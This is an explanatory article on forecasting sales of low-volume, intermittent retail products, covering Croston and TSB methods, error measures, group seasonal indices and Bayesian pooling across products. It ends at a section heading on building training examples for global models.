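# Forecasting low-volume retail products by learning across many products

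## Why low-volume products are hard to forecast one at a time

Retail demand forecasting estimates how many units of each product customers will buy over the coming days, weeks or months. Retailers use the estimates to order stock, divide it among stores, schedule staff and plan promotions. A budget needs monthly sales for a whole product category, but replenishment software, which keeps shelves full, needs the number of units of each product that each store will sell each day until the next delivery. Each combination of product and store needs its own forecasts, and Walmart has more than one billion such combinations, according to Fildes, Ma and Kolassa's *Retail forecasting* (2018), a review of research and practice.

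Each forecast is based on a product-store series, the record of how many units of one product sold in one store each day or week. Unlike the series for milk, the series for a low-volume product, such as one size of vacuum-cleaner bag, contains a few sales and many zeros. A forecaster can fit a local model to each series separately or fit a global model, with one set of parameters, to many series together. In a global model, the sales of other products help determine the parameters used to forecast each one. Local models remain the usual choice for series with many zeros, but their limits explain most of the interest in learning across products.

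### Short records, mostly zeros

A product can be popular across a chain and still sell rarely in each store. If a chain of 10,000 stores sells 30,000 units every month, the average store sells three, or about 0.1 a day. Forecasters call a sales series intermittent if some of its periods have zero sales, which is normal at store level in retail. Fildes and colleagues plotted the daily sales of 1,373 household cleaning items from a UK supermarket and found strong intermittence in 861 of them. *Forecasting intermittent inventory demands* (Syntetos, Babai and Gardner, 2015) used a year of weekly sales for 4,076 items of cheap costume jewellery. The median item sold once every 4.4 weeks, usually one or two units at a time, so its whole history contained about twelve sales.

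The best-known public example is the M5 data, 30,490 daily product-store series from Walmart, released for the 2020 M5 forecasting competition. They cover 3,049 products in ten stores over almost five and a half years, but many products went on sale only partway through the period and so have shorter usable records. Retailers keep adding, dropping and repackaging items, so a forecaster often cannot wait for more history, and waiting may not help much anyway. Petropoulos, Makridakis and Assimakopoulos (2014), in *‘Horses for Courses’ in demand forecasting*, tested 14 methods on simulated and real series and found that a longer history improved accuracy only a little. They also found that, for intermittent series, long gaps between sales hurt accuracy more than variation in the size of the sales did.

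A zero in the sales record is ambiguous. It may mean that the product was on the shelf and nobody bought it, or that the shelf was empty and demand is unknown. It may also mean that the product was not on sale, because the store had not yet introduced it, had dropped it or was closed. Other zeros are recording errors. Only the first kind belongs in an estimate of demand, and *Why do zeroes happen?* (2025) argues that mishandling the others leads forecasters to choose the wrong method.

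When a fast-selling product has a day without sales, a forecaster can often guess whether it was out of stock or there was no demand. If an item sells an average of five units a day and its sales occur at random, it has a 0.7% chance of selling nothing on a given day, so a day without sales probably indicates a problem. An item that averages 0.1 sales a day has a 13.5% chance of selling nothing for 20 days in a row. A gap of that length is only weak evidence of a problem, and the sales record alone cannot show whether the shelf was empty or demand was low.

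Outside information can explain some of the zeros. In the M5 data, a missing price means the store did not offer the product that week, so a forecaster can remove those zeros. But the data include no stock levels, so a forecaster cannot tell stock-outs from days when nobody wanted the product. How much stock-outs matter depends on the product. In *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales that marks stock-outs, the stock-out rate is below 2% after the 6 a.m. restocking and peaks at 26% by 8 p.m., so evening sales systematically understate demand. These figures are for perishable goods delivered daily and should not carry over to vacuum-cleaner bags.

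Stock records would help, but Fildes and colleagues call them notoriously inaccurate, and even accurate records do not show how many sales a store lost during a stock-out. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmacy sales forecasting, therefore labels stock-outs, closed outlets and incomplete data feeds separately and does not automatically convert any of them into a demand estimate. Much of the research on slow-moving retail items has ignored this problem. Fildes and colleagues found one exception, a model of Amazon's online sales that treats demand during a stock-out as unknown. Unmarked stock-outs also distort models that learn from many products at once.

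### Measuring intermittency

Two numbers describe how irregular a series is. The average demand interval, or ADI, is the mean number of periods from one period with a sale to the next. In practice, forecasters divide the total number of periods by the number with a sale, so a product that sells on 10 days out of 100 has an ADI of 10. The squared coefficient of variation, or CV², measures how much sale sizes vary. It is the square of the standard deviation of units sold divided by their mean, using only periods with a sale. If every sale is a single unit, CV² is zero. Cut-offs of 1.32 for ADI and 0.49 for CV² give four demand classes.

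| Class | ADI | CV² | Typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | below 1.32 | below 0.49 | sales in nearly every period, in similar amounts |
| Erratic | below 1.32 | 0.49 or more | sales in nearly every period, in very different amounts |
| Intermittent | 1.32 or more | below 0.49 | gaps between sales, similar amounts |
| Lumpy | 1.32 or more | 0.49 or more | gaps between sales, very different amounts |

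The intermittent class is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which covers any series with zeros. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ADI of 6.2 days and an average CV² of 0.4 across the M5 series. A series with those average values falls in the intermittent class.

Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, derived the cut-offs to choose between two forecasting formulas, Croston's method and a corrected version of it, not to mark natural boundaries between types of demand. They calculated each formula's expected squared error, assuming that sales occur at random with a constant probability, and found that the corrected version should have the lower error whenever ADI exceeds 1.32 or CV² exceeds 0.49. They then tested the rule on 3,000 series from the car industry, each 24 months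 long, with ADI between 1.04 and 2. Low-volume retail products have ADIs far above that range, so the rule always recommends the corrected formula and doesn't distinguish between them. Damato and colleagues therefore treat every series with at least one zero as intermittent.

A product's class is also unstable when it has few sales. A product with ten recorded sales, nine of one unit and one of three, has a CV² of about 0.25. If the largest sale had been five units, CV² would be about 0.73 and the product would move from intermittent to lumpy. ADI also depends on the time period used. A product that sells 0.1 units a day at random has an ADI of about 10.5 in daily data, 2.0 in weekly data and 1.05 in monthly data, where it counts as smooth. Adding up daily sales makes the series easier to handle but discards any information about weekend patterns.

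### Scoring a forecast when most days have no sale

Suppose that daily sales of this product, which average 0.1 units, follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events at a constant average rate. Nothing sells on 90.5% of days. A forecaster who knew the true rate would forecast 0.1 every day, with a mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between forecast and sales) of 0.18 units. Forecasting zero every day gives an error of 0.10, which is 45% lower, even though that forecast would never lead a store to reorder the product.

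The same happens with any series that has no sale on more than half of its days. Raising the forecast slightly above zero increases the absolute error by that amount on every day without a sale and reduces it by the same amount on every day with one. Because most days have no sale, the total error grows. The median minimises absolute error and the mean minimises squared error, as Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues explain in *Forecasting* (2020), and the median is zero when most days have no sales. Percentage errors fail because they divide by actual sales, which are usually zero here.

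Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, give this as their reason for scoring the competition on squared error. Their measure is the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE:

RMSSE = √[ (mean of (sales − forecast)² over the days forecast) ÷ (mean of (sales − previous day's sales)² over the history) ]

The denominator is the squared error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales. Dividing by it puts products with large and small sales on the same scale. The history starts at the first recorded sale, so blank days before a launch do not count.

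For the product that sells 0.1 units a day, forecasting the true rate over a long test gives an RMSSE of about 0.707, and forecasting zero every day gives about 0.742. The true rate now scores better, but only by about 5%. A forecast of 0.15, which is 50% too high, scores 0.716, only about 1% worse than the true rate. Random variation in daily sales, which no forecast can remove, accounts for nearly all of the score. Methods with similar RMSSEs at product-store level can therefore produce very different forecasts.

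Stock decisions need more than an average. A store that wants to meet demand on 95 days out of 100 needs the 95% quantile, the level that sales stay at or below with that probability. The standard error measure for a quantile forecast is pinball loss, also called quantile loss. For a quantile q, a forecast f and actual sales y:

- loss = q × (y − f) when sales reach or exceed the forecast
- loss = (1 − q) × (f − y) when sales fall short of it

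When q is 0.95, pinball loss is 0.95 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.05 for each unit it is too high, so the best forecast moves up toward sales on busy days. When q is 0.5, pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the all-zero forecast again has the lowest loss. For the product that sells 0.1 units a day on average, even the 90% quantile of daily sales is zero, and the 95% quantile is one unit. Damato and colleagues score only quantiles from 0.5 upward, because the lower ones are generally zero.

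### Croston's method and TSB

The simplest local method in common use is exponential smoothing. After each period, the forecaster takes a weighted average of the latest sales and the old forecast, with a small weight α, typically between 0.05 and 0.2, on the latest sales. When sales are sparse, the forecast jumps after each sale and then falls until the next one. For example, if the forecast is 0.10 and α is 0.1, a sale of one unit raises it to 0.19. Stores tend to reorder just after a sale, when the forecast is highest, and Syntetos, Babai and Gardner point out that this leaves them with too much stock most of the time.

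J. D. Croston proposed a remedy in 1972 that is still the standard starting point. It splits the series into the size of each sale and the interval since the previous one, and smooths the two separately:

1. On a day with no sale, change nothing.
2. On a day with a sale of D units, Q days after the previous sale, update the size estimate: new Z = α × D + (1 − α) × old Z.
3. Update the interval estimate in the same way: new P = α × Q + (1 − α) × old P.
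4. Forecast Z ÷ P units a day.

Suppose Z is 1.2 units, P is 10 days and α is 0.1, which gives a forecast of 0.12 units a day. A customer then buys two units, 15 days after the last sale. Z rises to 1.28 and P to 10.5, so the forecast no longer jumps after the sale and rises only from 0.120 to 0.122.

The method is also biased, because dividing by an uncertain interval inflates the forecast on average. For example, intervals of 8 and 12 days average 10 days, a rate of 0.100 per day, but their individual rates, 0.125 and 0.083, average 0.104. Aris Syntetos and John Boylan corrected for this by multiplying the forecast by (1 − α/2). Their version, the Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA), is the one used to derive the demand classes.

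Both versions update their estimates only on a sale, so a product that stops selling keeps its last forecast indefinitely. The TSB method, named after Ruud Teunter, Syntetos and Zied Babai, instead smooths the probability of a sale rather than the interval between sales. Every day the forecaster sets the new probability to β × (1 if there was a sale, 0 if not) + (1 − β) × the old probability, where β is a second smoothing weight. The size estimate still changes only on a sale, and the forecast is probability times size. While nothing sells, the forecast decays exponentially. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (2013) describes this decay and proposes a slower one. With β at 0.02, a forecast of 0.128 units a day falls to 0.038 after 60 days without a sale.

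This speed is a drawback for products that sell rarely but steadily. The same β cuts the forecast by a third after 20 days without a sale, and a product that steadily sells 0.1 units a day has a run like that fairly often. An unnoticed stock-out is worse, because TSB lowers the forecast while the shelf is empty, and a replenishment system that relies on the forecast is then less likely to refill it.

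Both methods forecast the same number for every day ahead, with no weekly cycle, season or response to a price cut. They also forecast only the average, so a store that needs a 95% quantile must assume a distribution around it. Fildes and colleagues note that most tests of these methods used spare parts and industrial goods. The exception they cite is a 2016 study by Stephan Kolassa, who assessed distributions built on Croston's method for retail sales and found that they performed very poorly. Among the regression models in that study, the best included day-of-week patterns and no other influences.

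### Ten sales in a hundred days

A local model can easily include a day-of-week pattern, but that pattern is nearly impossible to estimate from one low-volume product's sales.

A product that sells 0.1 units a day has about 10 sales in 100 days of history. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard deviation of that count is the square root of 10, or about 3.2, so the estimated daily rate has a standard error of about 32%. True rates from roughly 0.04 to 0.16 units a day are consistent with those sales. The error shrinks with the square root of the length of the history, so halving it would take 400 days of sales data.

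Suppose that customers buy 20% more of the product on Saturdays. A hundred days contain about 14 Saturdays, so the expected Saturday total is 1.4 units without the uplift and 1.7 with it. Chance alone moves the actual total by more than a unit, so the product might sell none, one or three on Saturdays with or without the uplift. To separate the two expected totals by even two standard deviations, the forecaster would need about 1,000 Saturdays, or 19 years of sales of an unchanging product in an unchanging store.

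With 1,000 such products, the same 100 days are enough to detect the uplift. Their combined Saturday sales come to about 1,430 units without the uplift and 1,715 with it. The standard deviations of these totals are about 38 and 41 units, so the totals are about seven standard deviations apart. The baseline has to be estimated from the other six days of the week, but the products sell about 8,600 units on those days, so this adds little uncertainty. Each product's own rate is still as uncertain as before.

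The calculation assumes that the products' sales are independent Poisson counts. But products in the same store are affected by the same weather and crowds. If these make total sales on any given Saturday vary by 10% around their usual level, the separation drops from seven standard deviations to about five. Adding products cannot then raise it past about eight, because they all share the same 14 Saturdays. Customers who buy several units at once also weaken the evidence.

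The other assumption is that every product has the same uplift, and the total cannot show whether this is true. If half the products gain 40% on Saturdays and the rest gain nothing, the total is still 1,715, but a forecast that adds 20% to each product is wrong for all 1,000.

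## Group seasonal patterns and shrinkage toward a group average

A Saturday uplift shared by a group of products can give better forecasts than a separate uplift for each product, even if the shared one is slightly wrong for all of them. Forecasters used this fact long before they fitted global models. The oldest methods forecast each product separately but take one component of the forecast from a group: the seasonal pattern, the movement of the total, the typical sales rate or the response to a price cut. The group's value is never exactly right for any one product, but for a low-volume product it is usually more accurate than a value estimated from the product's own ten or twenty sales.

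### Seasonal indices from a product group

A seasonal index is a multiplier for one part of a cycle, such as a day of the week or a month of the year. The forecaster calculates a product's Saturday index by dividing its average Saturday sales by its average daily sales. If the product sells 0.1 units on an average day and its Saturday index is 1.2, the forecast for next Saturday is 0.12 units. The forecaster can also calculate a group seasonal index from many products together and multiply it by each product's own average.

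Dalhart proposed in 1974 that forecasters average the individual indices of the products in a group. Withycombe, in *Forecasting with combined seasonal indices* (1989), instead calculated one set of indices from the total sales of a product line. The choice matters when a group contains low-volume products. Suppose three products have 98 days of history, including 14 Saturdays. One sold 980 units, 168 of them on Saturdays, so its Saturday index is 1.2. The other two sold ten units each, one with four Saturday sales and the other with none, so their indices are 2.8 and 0. Dalhart's average is 1.33, because each noisy index counts as much as the reliable one. Withycombe's index is 1.20. But 98% of the total comes from the large product, so if slow sellers have a different weekly pattern, Withycombe's index will not reflect it.

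The early tests were small and mostly favourable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues summarise them in *Generalised Estimators for Seasonal Forecasting by Combining Grouping with Shrinkage Approaches*. Dalhart simulated 100 series of 24 months each and found a lower average absolute error with the group index than with individual indices. Withycombe used real sales of 29 products in six product lines from three companies. Total squared error fell in all six lines, but forecasts improved for only 17 of the 29 products. In 1993, Bunn and Vassilopoulos compared the methods on 54 weekly series of 42 observations each. Both group indices beat the individual ones, and Withycombe's did better than Dalhart's.

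Dekker and colleagues, in *How to use aggregation and combined forecasting to improve seasonal demand forecasts* (2004), adapted Holt–Winters smoothing, a form of exponential smoothing that tracks a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. They estimated the seasonal pattern for the group and the level and trend for each product. On sales data from two Dutch wholesalers, the average reduction in squared error was three times as large as earlier studies of shared seasonal patterns had reported. The method addresses a problem that van Donselaar had analysed mathematically in *Forecasting seasonal demand* (2003). Holt–Winters forecasts get worse as demand becomes more uncertain relative to its average and as sales histories get shorter, and wider assortments and shorter product lives cause both.

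### When the group index beats the product's own

Chen and Boylan (2007), in *Use of individual and group seasonal indices in subaggregate demand forecasting*, derived rules for choosing between the two kinds of index. Boylan, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices*, extended the analysis to products whose seasonal patterns differ. In their simplest model, sales are the product's average, plus a seasonal effect, plus random variation. The reduction in expected squared error from using the group's seasonal effect works out as:

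gain = (q − 1) ÷ (q × r) × (V − V_total ÷ m²) − d²

- q is the number of seasons in a cycle and r the number of complete cycles in the history
- V is the variance of the product's random variation, and V_total the variance of the group total's
- m is the number of products in the group
- d is the gap between the product's true seasonal effect and the group's average effect

If all products share one pattern, d is zero and the group average is more accurate whenever V is greater than V_total ÷ m². With m equally noisy products that vary independently, V_total is m × V, so the condition becomes V > V ÷ m and the group average is better for every product. If the same weather and crowds move all the products together, V_total can rise as far as m² × V, where the group average is no better than a product's own estimate. The group average is worse for a steady product in a noisy group. It is also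 worse for a product with a long history and an unusual pattern, because the first term shrinks as r grows and d² does not.

When seasonal effects multiply the average, the group index is better if the product's squared coefficient of variation (the random variance of its sales divided by the square of their mean) is greater than that of the group total. Low-volume products easily meet this condition. Under the Poisson assumption, the variance equals the mean, so the ratio is one divided by average sales. This is 10 for a product that sells 0.1 units a day and 0.01 for a group that sells 100.

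The group's weekday indices can be the better choice even when the product's true pattern is quite different. For a product that sells 0.1 units a day and has 14 weeks of history, its own estimates become the better choice only when its true indices differ from the group's by more than a typical 0.78. In the earlier example of 1,000 products with mixed Saturday uplifts, the common 20% was wrong by 0.2 for each product, well within this limit. With the same history, the limit for a product that sells ten units a day is 0.078.

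Even so, the group indices are little better for the slow product than no indices at all. Suppose that Saturday sales are 20% above an average day's. For the product that sells 0.1 units a day, using its own seven indices raises the expected squared error 7.1% above the minimum that random variation allows, compared with 1.0% for the group's indices and 1.1% for a flat forecast with no weekly pattern. Nearly all of the gain from switching to group indices therefore comes from dropping seven badly estimated numbers, which a test that compares only individual and group indices cannot show. The group pattern is more useful when seasons are strong, as for insect spray or Christmas decorations.

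The best-documented test used five years of monthly sales for 218 products from a lighting company. Boylan and colleagues applied Dalhart's indices within the company's seven product groups, which reduced the typical squared error by 19% one month ahead but only 4% nine months ahead, compared with individual indices. The group indices had larger percentage errors than individual indices at six and nine months. Choosing between group and individual indices for each product reduced squared error by 20–23% at every horizon, but the researchers appear to have made the choices using errors from the test year, which would overstate the gain. The make-up of the groups hardly mattered. One clustering method put 209 of the 218 products in a single group and did about as well as the company's own groups.

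The median of these products sold about 3,450 units a month and the slowest sold 192, so none was low-volume. Chen and Boylan (2008), in *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*, also found that group indices outperform individual ones, but they used the same lighting data, so this is not independent evidence.

Another option is to keep the product's own seasonal effect but shrink it toward zero. Zhang and colleagues derived the fraction to keep as S² ÷ (S² + (q − 1) ÷ (q × r) × V), where S is the true effect. For the product that sells 0.1 units a day, a 20% Saturday uplift is an effect of 0.02 units, and the formula keeps 6% of the estimate from 14 weeks of sales. For an effect averaged over 1,000 such products, it keeps 98%. The forecaster does not know the true effect, so Zhang and colleagues' guarantee of improvement holds only in theory. In practice,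 Bunn and Vassilopoulos got good results in 1999 by shrinking individual indices toward the group's instead of toward zero.

### Top-down forecasts

A top-down forecast predicts the total sales of a group of products, such as all vacuum-cleaner bags in a store, and then splits that total among the products, usually by each product's share of past sales. If the group is forecast to sell 12 units next Saturday and a product has made up 1% of the group's past sales, its forecast is 0.12 units.

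Top-down forecasting is almost the same as Withycombe's method when the shares come from the same period as the total. A product's share is its sales divided by the group's sales, and the group forecast is the group's average multiplied by a seasonal index and any growth. The group's sales cancel, leaving the product's own average multiplied by the index and the growth. Top-down forecasting therefore gives a low-volume product a better season and trend but does not improve the estimate of its sales rate. A product with 10 of the group's 1,000 sales has a share of 1% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is the same 32% uncertainty as before.

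The split can also go wrong when something affects only one product. If a price cut on the bestseller raises the group's forecast by 30%, fixed shares raise the forecast of every other product by 30% too, although customers are probably switching away from them. So top-down forecasts suit influences that affect the whole group, such as holidays and store traffic, but the forecaster has to handle each product's own prices separately.

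### Shrinking a sales rate toward the group's

The uncertainty that remains is in the product's average rate of sale. Partial pooling reduces it by combining the product's own record with the spread of rates in its group. The simplest version, the gamma-Poisson model, has two assumptions, where λ stands for a product's true daily sales rate:

1. The product's sales over n days, y, follow a Poisson distribution with mean n × λ. The probability of selling y units is then proportional to λ^y × e^(−nλ).
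2. Across the group, the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, with shape a and rate b. The density of λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the group's mean rate is a ÷ b.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability with new evidence, multiplies the two expressions. The product is λ^(a+y−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ), another gamma distribution, with shape a + y and rate b + n. Its mean is the pooled estimate:

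estimate = (a + y) ÷ (b + n) = w × (y ÷ n) + (1 − w) × (a ÷ b), where w = n ÷ (n + b)

The estimate is a weighted average of the product's own rate and the group's, and the weight on the product's own rate grows with the number of days observed. If a group has a shape parameter of 2 and a rate parameter of 20 days, its mean is 0.1 units a day, and the formula treats every product in the group as if it had 20 extra days of history in which it sold two units.

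| Product's record | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | none | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0 sales in 50 days | 0 | 0.71 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 1 sale in 50 days | 0.020 | 0.71 | 3/70 = 0.043 |
| 80 sales in 400 days | 0.200 | 0.95 | 82/420 = 0.195 |

Empirical Bayes estimates the group's shape and rate parameters from the data. Suppose that many products each have 100 days of history, with an average rate of 0.1 units a day and a variance of 0.006 between their observed rates. Random variation would produce a variance of 0.1 ÷ 100, or 0.001, so the true rates have a variance of 0.005. The rate parameter is the mean divided by this variance, which is 20 days, and the shape is the mean times the rate parameter, which is 2. If the products differed less, the rate parameter would be larger and the shrinkage stronger.

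The expected squared error of the pooled rate, averaged across a group that fits the assumptions, is w times that of a product's own rate. This is a 29% reduction with 50 days of history and 5% with 400 days. Most of the error in a daily sales forecast is random variation, so with 50 days of history, pooling reduces the squared error for the next day's sales by only about 0.6%. It reduces the squared error for total sales over the next 30 days by 11%, because an error in the rate adds up from day to day while random variation partly cancels out. Scores for single days understate the benefit of pooling for someone ordering a month's stock.

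The pooled estimate also comes with a distribution. For the product with one sale in 50 days, the model's 95% quantile for sales over the next 30 days is four units, compared with two under a Poisson distribution at the product's own rate of 0.02 per day. The model's quantile is higher partly because its estimated rate is higher and partly because it allows for uncertainty about that rate.

Only days when customers could buy the product belong in n. If the shelf was empty for 20 of the 50 days, the estimate is 3/50, or 0.060 units a day instead of 0.043. Unmarked stock-outs lower both the product's own count and the group mean toward which every other product's estimate moves.

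The simple formula counts a sale from last year as much as one from yesterday. A common remedy is to multiply the product's sales count and day count by a factor slightly below one each day before adding the new observation. This helps the forecast react to change, but it also limits the day count, so the shrinkage never disappears. With a factor of 0.99, the day count never exceeds 100, so in a group with a rate parameter of 20 days the group's mean always keeps at least a sixth of the weight.

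*TSB-HB* (Bai and Chu, 2025) applies partial pooling to both parts of the TSB method, the probability of a sale and the size of a sale. For the probability, the weight on the product's own record is n ÷ (n + φ), where φ corresponds to b. For the size, the weight depends on the number of sales, not the number of days, because a day without a sale carries no information about size. On 3,649 products from an online retailer, pooling barely changed the estimates of the sale probability, which had a correlation of 0.999 with the separate estimates. It changed the estimates of size more, with a correlation of 0.92.

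They also tested 5,000 intermittent series from the M5 data, fitting on the first third of each history and forecasting the rest. Their method had an RMSSE of 1.104, against 1.227 for ordinary TSB and 1.113 for the Syntetos–Boylan approximation. The gain over the Syntetos–Boylan approximation is under 1%, and it combines the effects of pooling and the new model.

Their comparison with and without pooling, on the online retailer's data, is more informative. Pooling cut mean absolute error from 5.99 to 5.66 units but slightly worsened RMSSE, from 1.178 to 1.180. It also moved the average error from −0.11 to −0.80 units. This means the pooled forecasts were too low, since Croston's method, which tends to forecast too high, has a positive average error. For series with many zeros, lower forecasts reduce absolute error whether or not they are better, so this test is weak evidence that pooling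 made the averages more accurate.

### Hierarchical models of counts

A hierarchical Bayesian model pools many parameters per product, such as the level, the seasonal effects, the response to price and the amount of random variation, whereas the gamma-Poisson model pools only one. Each product has its own value of every parameter, the values for a group follow a common distribution, and the forecaster estimates the values and the distribution together.

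In *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, Chapados (2014) built such a model for supply-chain data. Sales in each period follow a negative binomial distribution, which resembles the Poisson but allows more variation. The model adds extra probability at zero for events such as stock-outs. The logarithm of expected sales drifts over time but tends to return to a long-run level. Seasonal terms and promotions shift it up or down, and the coefficients for each series come from a distribution shared by the group.

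The dataset closest to low-volume retail contains weekly sales of a glue stick at 2,033 US locations. Weeks with a sale were four weeks apart on average, and a location typically sold one or two units in such a week. One week ahead, the model's relative squared error was 1.112, against 1.126 for Croston's method and 1.122 for an earlier negative binomial model. It did better on likelihood, which measures how much probability a forecast gives to the actual outcome. But Chapados fitted each series separately in these comparisons, so the results support the choice of distribution but provide no evidence about sharing information across series.

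He also tested sharing on bug spray at 24 locations, giving the model the full history for four of them and only the last four weeks for the other 20. On those 20, the shared model had 46% lower squared error and 18% lower absolute error than separate models. It learned the seasonal pattern from the four complete histories, since the short ones did not cover enough time to show it. These conditions are close to the best case for pooling, because the data cover a single strongly seasonal product that sells in nearly every week, at about six units a time. The gain would probably be smaller for a mixed group of products that each sell once a month.

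Computing time limits these models because retailers have millions of series. Chapados used an approximation that took a few seconds per series, while a full simulation took 30 times as long. *Bayesian Intermittent Demand Forecasting for Large Inventories* (Seeger, Salinas and Flunkert, 2016) describes a design from Amazon that fits each item separately so that many computers can share the work. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting at Scale* (Seeger, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2017) describes an extended version that forecasts a day's sales in three stages: whether anything sells, whether exactly one unit sells and, if more, how many. Each stage depends on a drifting level and on features such as holidays and price changes.

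The system shares little information across items. A penalty pulls each item's parameters toward common centres, and if an item has fewer than seven usable days for a stage, the system skips fitting and uses the common values. A low-volume product that has sold on only six days therefore gets its sale sizes entirely from the common values. In the comments that NIPS published with the 2016 version, a reviewer objected that the model still treated all items in isolation.

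Seeger and colleagues tested the extended version on 534,884 items with zero sales on 83% of days. Their baseline was the earlier negative binomial model that Chapados had used. For total demand over the first 56 days, the loss was 5% lower than the baseline's at the 90% quantile and 8% lower at the median. On a subset of 39,700 fast- and medium-selling items, the reductions were 20% and 16%, so the slower items gained much less. On the full set without holiday and price features, the model was no better than the baseline at the median and 11% worse at the 90% quantile. The baseline had a similar penalty pulling estimates toward common values, so these figures do not measure the benefit of sharing either.

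Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, share seasonal patterns with less computation. Their model has one part for whether a product sells on a given day and another for how many units sell if it does, and both adapt as new sales arrive. They estimate the day-of-week pattern from more aggregated sales, where it is clearer, and pass it to each product's model, which can still adjust it. This puts Withycombe's idea inside a full probability model, and because the product models stay separate, the method scales to many products. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (2019) uses two pasta products to illustrate why sharing helps. Sales of both follow the store's weekly traffic, but each product's sales are also very noisy.

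The data came from a US supermarket chain and covered 179 products in one store over 2,192 days, but the worked examples used only a handful of those products. A companion paper, *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018), separates the number of customers who buy a product from the number of units each one takes, and its examples show better accuracy on several measures. These results give the approach some support, but they don't show how it performs over a whole assortment.

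The most direct evidence on slow sellers comes from Pitkin, Manolopoulou and Ross (2018), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling of sparse count processes in retail analytics*. They studied 17 tablet computers sold in five south London supermarkets, combining sales across the stores. One tablet accounted for 75% of sales, and the other 16 each sold on 0.3% to 4% of days. Their model uses price, weekday, month and a Christmas indicator, and lets a sale raise the chance of another in the following days. They fitted it on 364 days, with and without pooling across tablets, and tested it on the next 100 days, which included Christmas.

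They scored the forecasts of whether each tablet would sell on each day by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities given to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. In total, pooling helped. Splitting the published scores by tablet changes the picture:

| Tablets | Separate parameters | Pooled parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The one fast seller | −60.85 | −55.87 |
| The 16 slow sellers together | −153.52 | −153.63 |
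| All 17 | −214.37 | −209.50 |

The whole gain from pooling came from the tablet that needed it least. Among the slow sellers, seven forecasts improved and nine got worse. A version in which a sale of one tablet also raised the chance of selling others of the same brand scored slightly better overall, at −207.65, and in that version pooling gave the slow sellers a small net gain of about 0.5. With so few sales in the test period, neither difference is large enough to be conclusive.

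### Pooling price and promotion effects

The effect of price cuts is the hardest part of a low-volume product's behaviour to estimate, because few of its sales fall on promotion days. The forecaster can fit a regression for each product, which gives an estimated effect and a standard error s, and then shrink the estimated effects toward their mean. If the true effects have variance τ² between products, the weight on a product's own estimate is τ² ÷ (τ² + s²).

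Suppose that promotions double sales in a typical product and that the logarithm of the uplift has a standard deviation of 0.3 between products. A slow product sells one unit in 10 promotion days and nine units in 90 ordinary days, so it sells at the same rate with and without promotions. The variance of its estimated log uplift is roughly 1/1 + 1/9, or 1.11, so its own estimate gets a weight of 7% and the group average gets the rest. The pooled forecast multiplies sales by 1.9 during promotions. For a product that sells 100 times as many units in the same proportions, its own estimate gets a weight of 89%, and the pooled uplift is only 8%.

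If the slow product sells nothing during promotions, the logarithm of its uplift is undefined and this two-step method fails. A hierarchical count model avoids this by estimating the effects directly from the counts. Chapados, and Pitkin and colleagues, both pool regression effects this way, but neither reports how much the pooled price effects contribute on their own.

Robert Blattberg and Edward George applied shrinkage to promotions early on, in *Shrinkage estimation of price and promotional elasticities* (1991). Separate regressions for each brand and chain often gave implausible effects, such as sales rising with price, and shrinking the estimates toward one another made them more plausible. Özden Gür Ali and Efe Pınar, in *Multi-period-ahead forecasting with residual extrapolation and information sharing* (2016), fitted regressions to groups of series from a large Turkish retailer,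 so that stores and categories shared seasonal and marketing effects. They then forecast the residuals from recent residuals of the same and related series. This method beat both Holt–Winters smoothing and a standard pooled regression. They forecast sales of whole categories in each store, which have far fewer zeros than sales of single products in a store, so the size of the gain may not carry over to low-volume products.

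### When the group is the wrong one

Shrinkage improves the estimate for the average product in a group but can badly distort it for an unusual one. If a new product that really sells one unit a day joins the earlier group with a shape of 2 and a rate of 20 days, its pooled estimate after 20 days and 20 sales is 22/40, or 0.55. A store that orders to this forecast will run short, even though the product's own sales already clearly showed a higher rate. The estimate can also be too high. For a product that sells one unit every 200 days, the expected estimate after 100 days is about 0.021 units a day, about four times the true rate.

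The second error affected a tablet that sold one unit in the 364 training days and none in the 100 test days. The separate model put its daily chance of a sale at about 0.3%. Pooling raised this to about 2%, which lowered the tablet's score from −0.32 to −2.04. Another tablet also had one sale in its training history and none at the previous Christmas, but it sold during the test Christmas. Pooling improved its score from −14.01 to −11.79, because the model had learned the Christmas effect from the other tablets. The forecaster could not have known from the two sales records which tablet to pool.

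An unusual product can also distort the estimates for the others. Fitting the gamma distribution to the training sales of all 17 tablets gives a rate parameter of about 1.2 days, because the bestseller makes the products look very varied. The formula then does almost no shrinking, even for a tablet with a single sale. Without the bestseller, the parameter is about 46 days, and the estimates for the other 16 tablets shrink much more toward the group average.

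Forecasters can limit the damage by grouping products by traits known before any sales, such as brand, price band or pack size, and letting the group mean depend on those traits. They can also follow Chen and Boylan and pool only the products whose own data are noisier than the group's. Global models raise the same question of which products belong together. Fildes and colleagues conclude that pooling is often a good strategy for product-level retail forecasts, but that its success depends on the data and on how far common factors drive sales. It is hard to check whether slow sellers belong together. The 16 tablet products had 133 sales in a year, too few to show whether they belonged in one group.

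## Fitting one forecasting function to many products

A global model is one function that turns a product's recent sales into a forecast. The forecaster fits it to data from many products and then applies it to every product. This avoids most of the decisions that a hierarchical model requires in advance about which parameters the products in a group share and what distribution those parameters follow. The forecaster does not have to assign products to named groups, but still has to choose which products go into the training data.

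### Turning sales records into training examples

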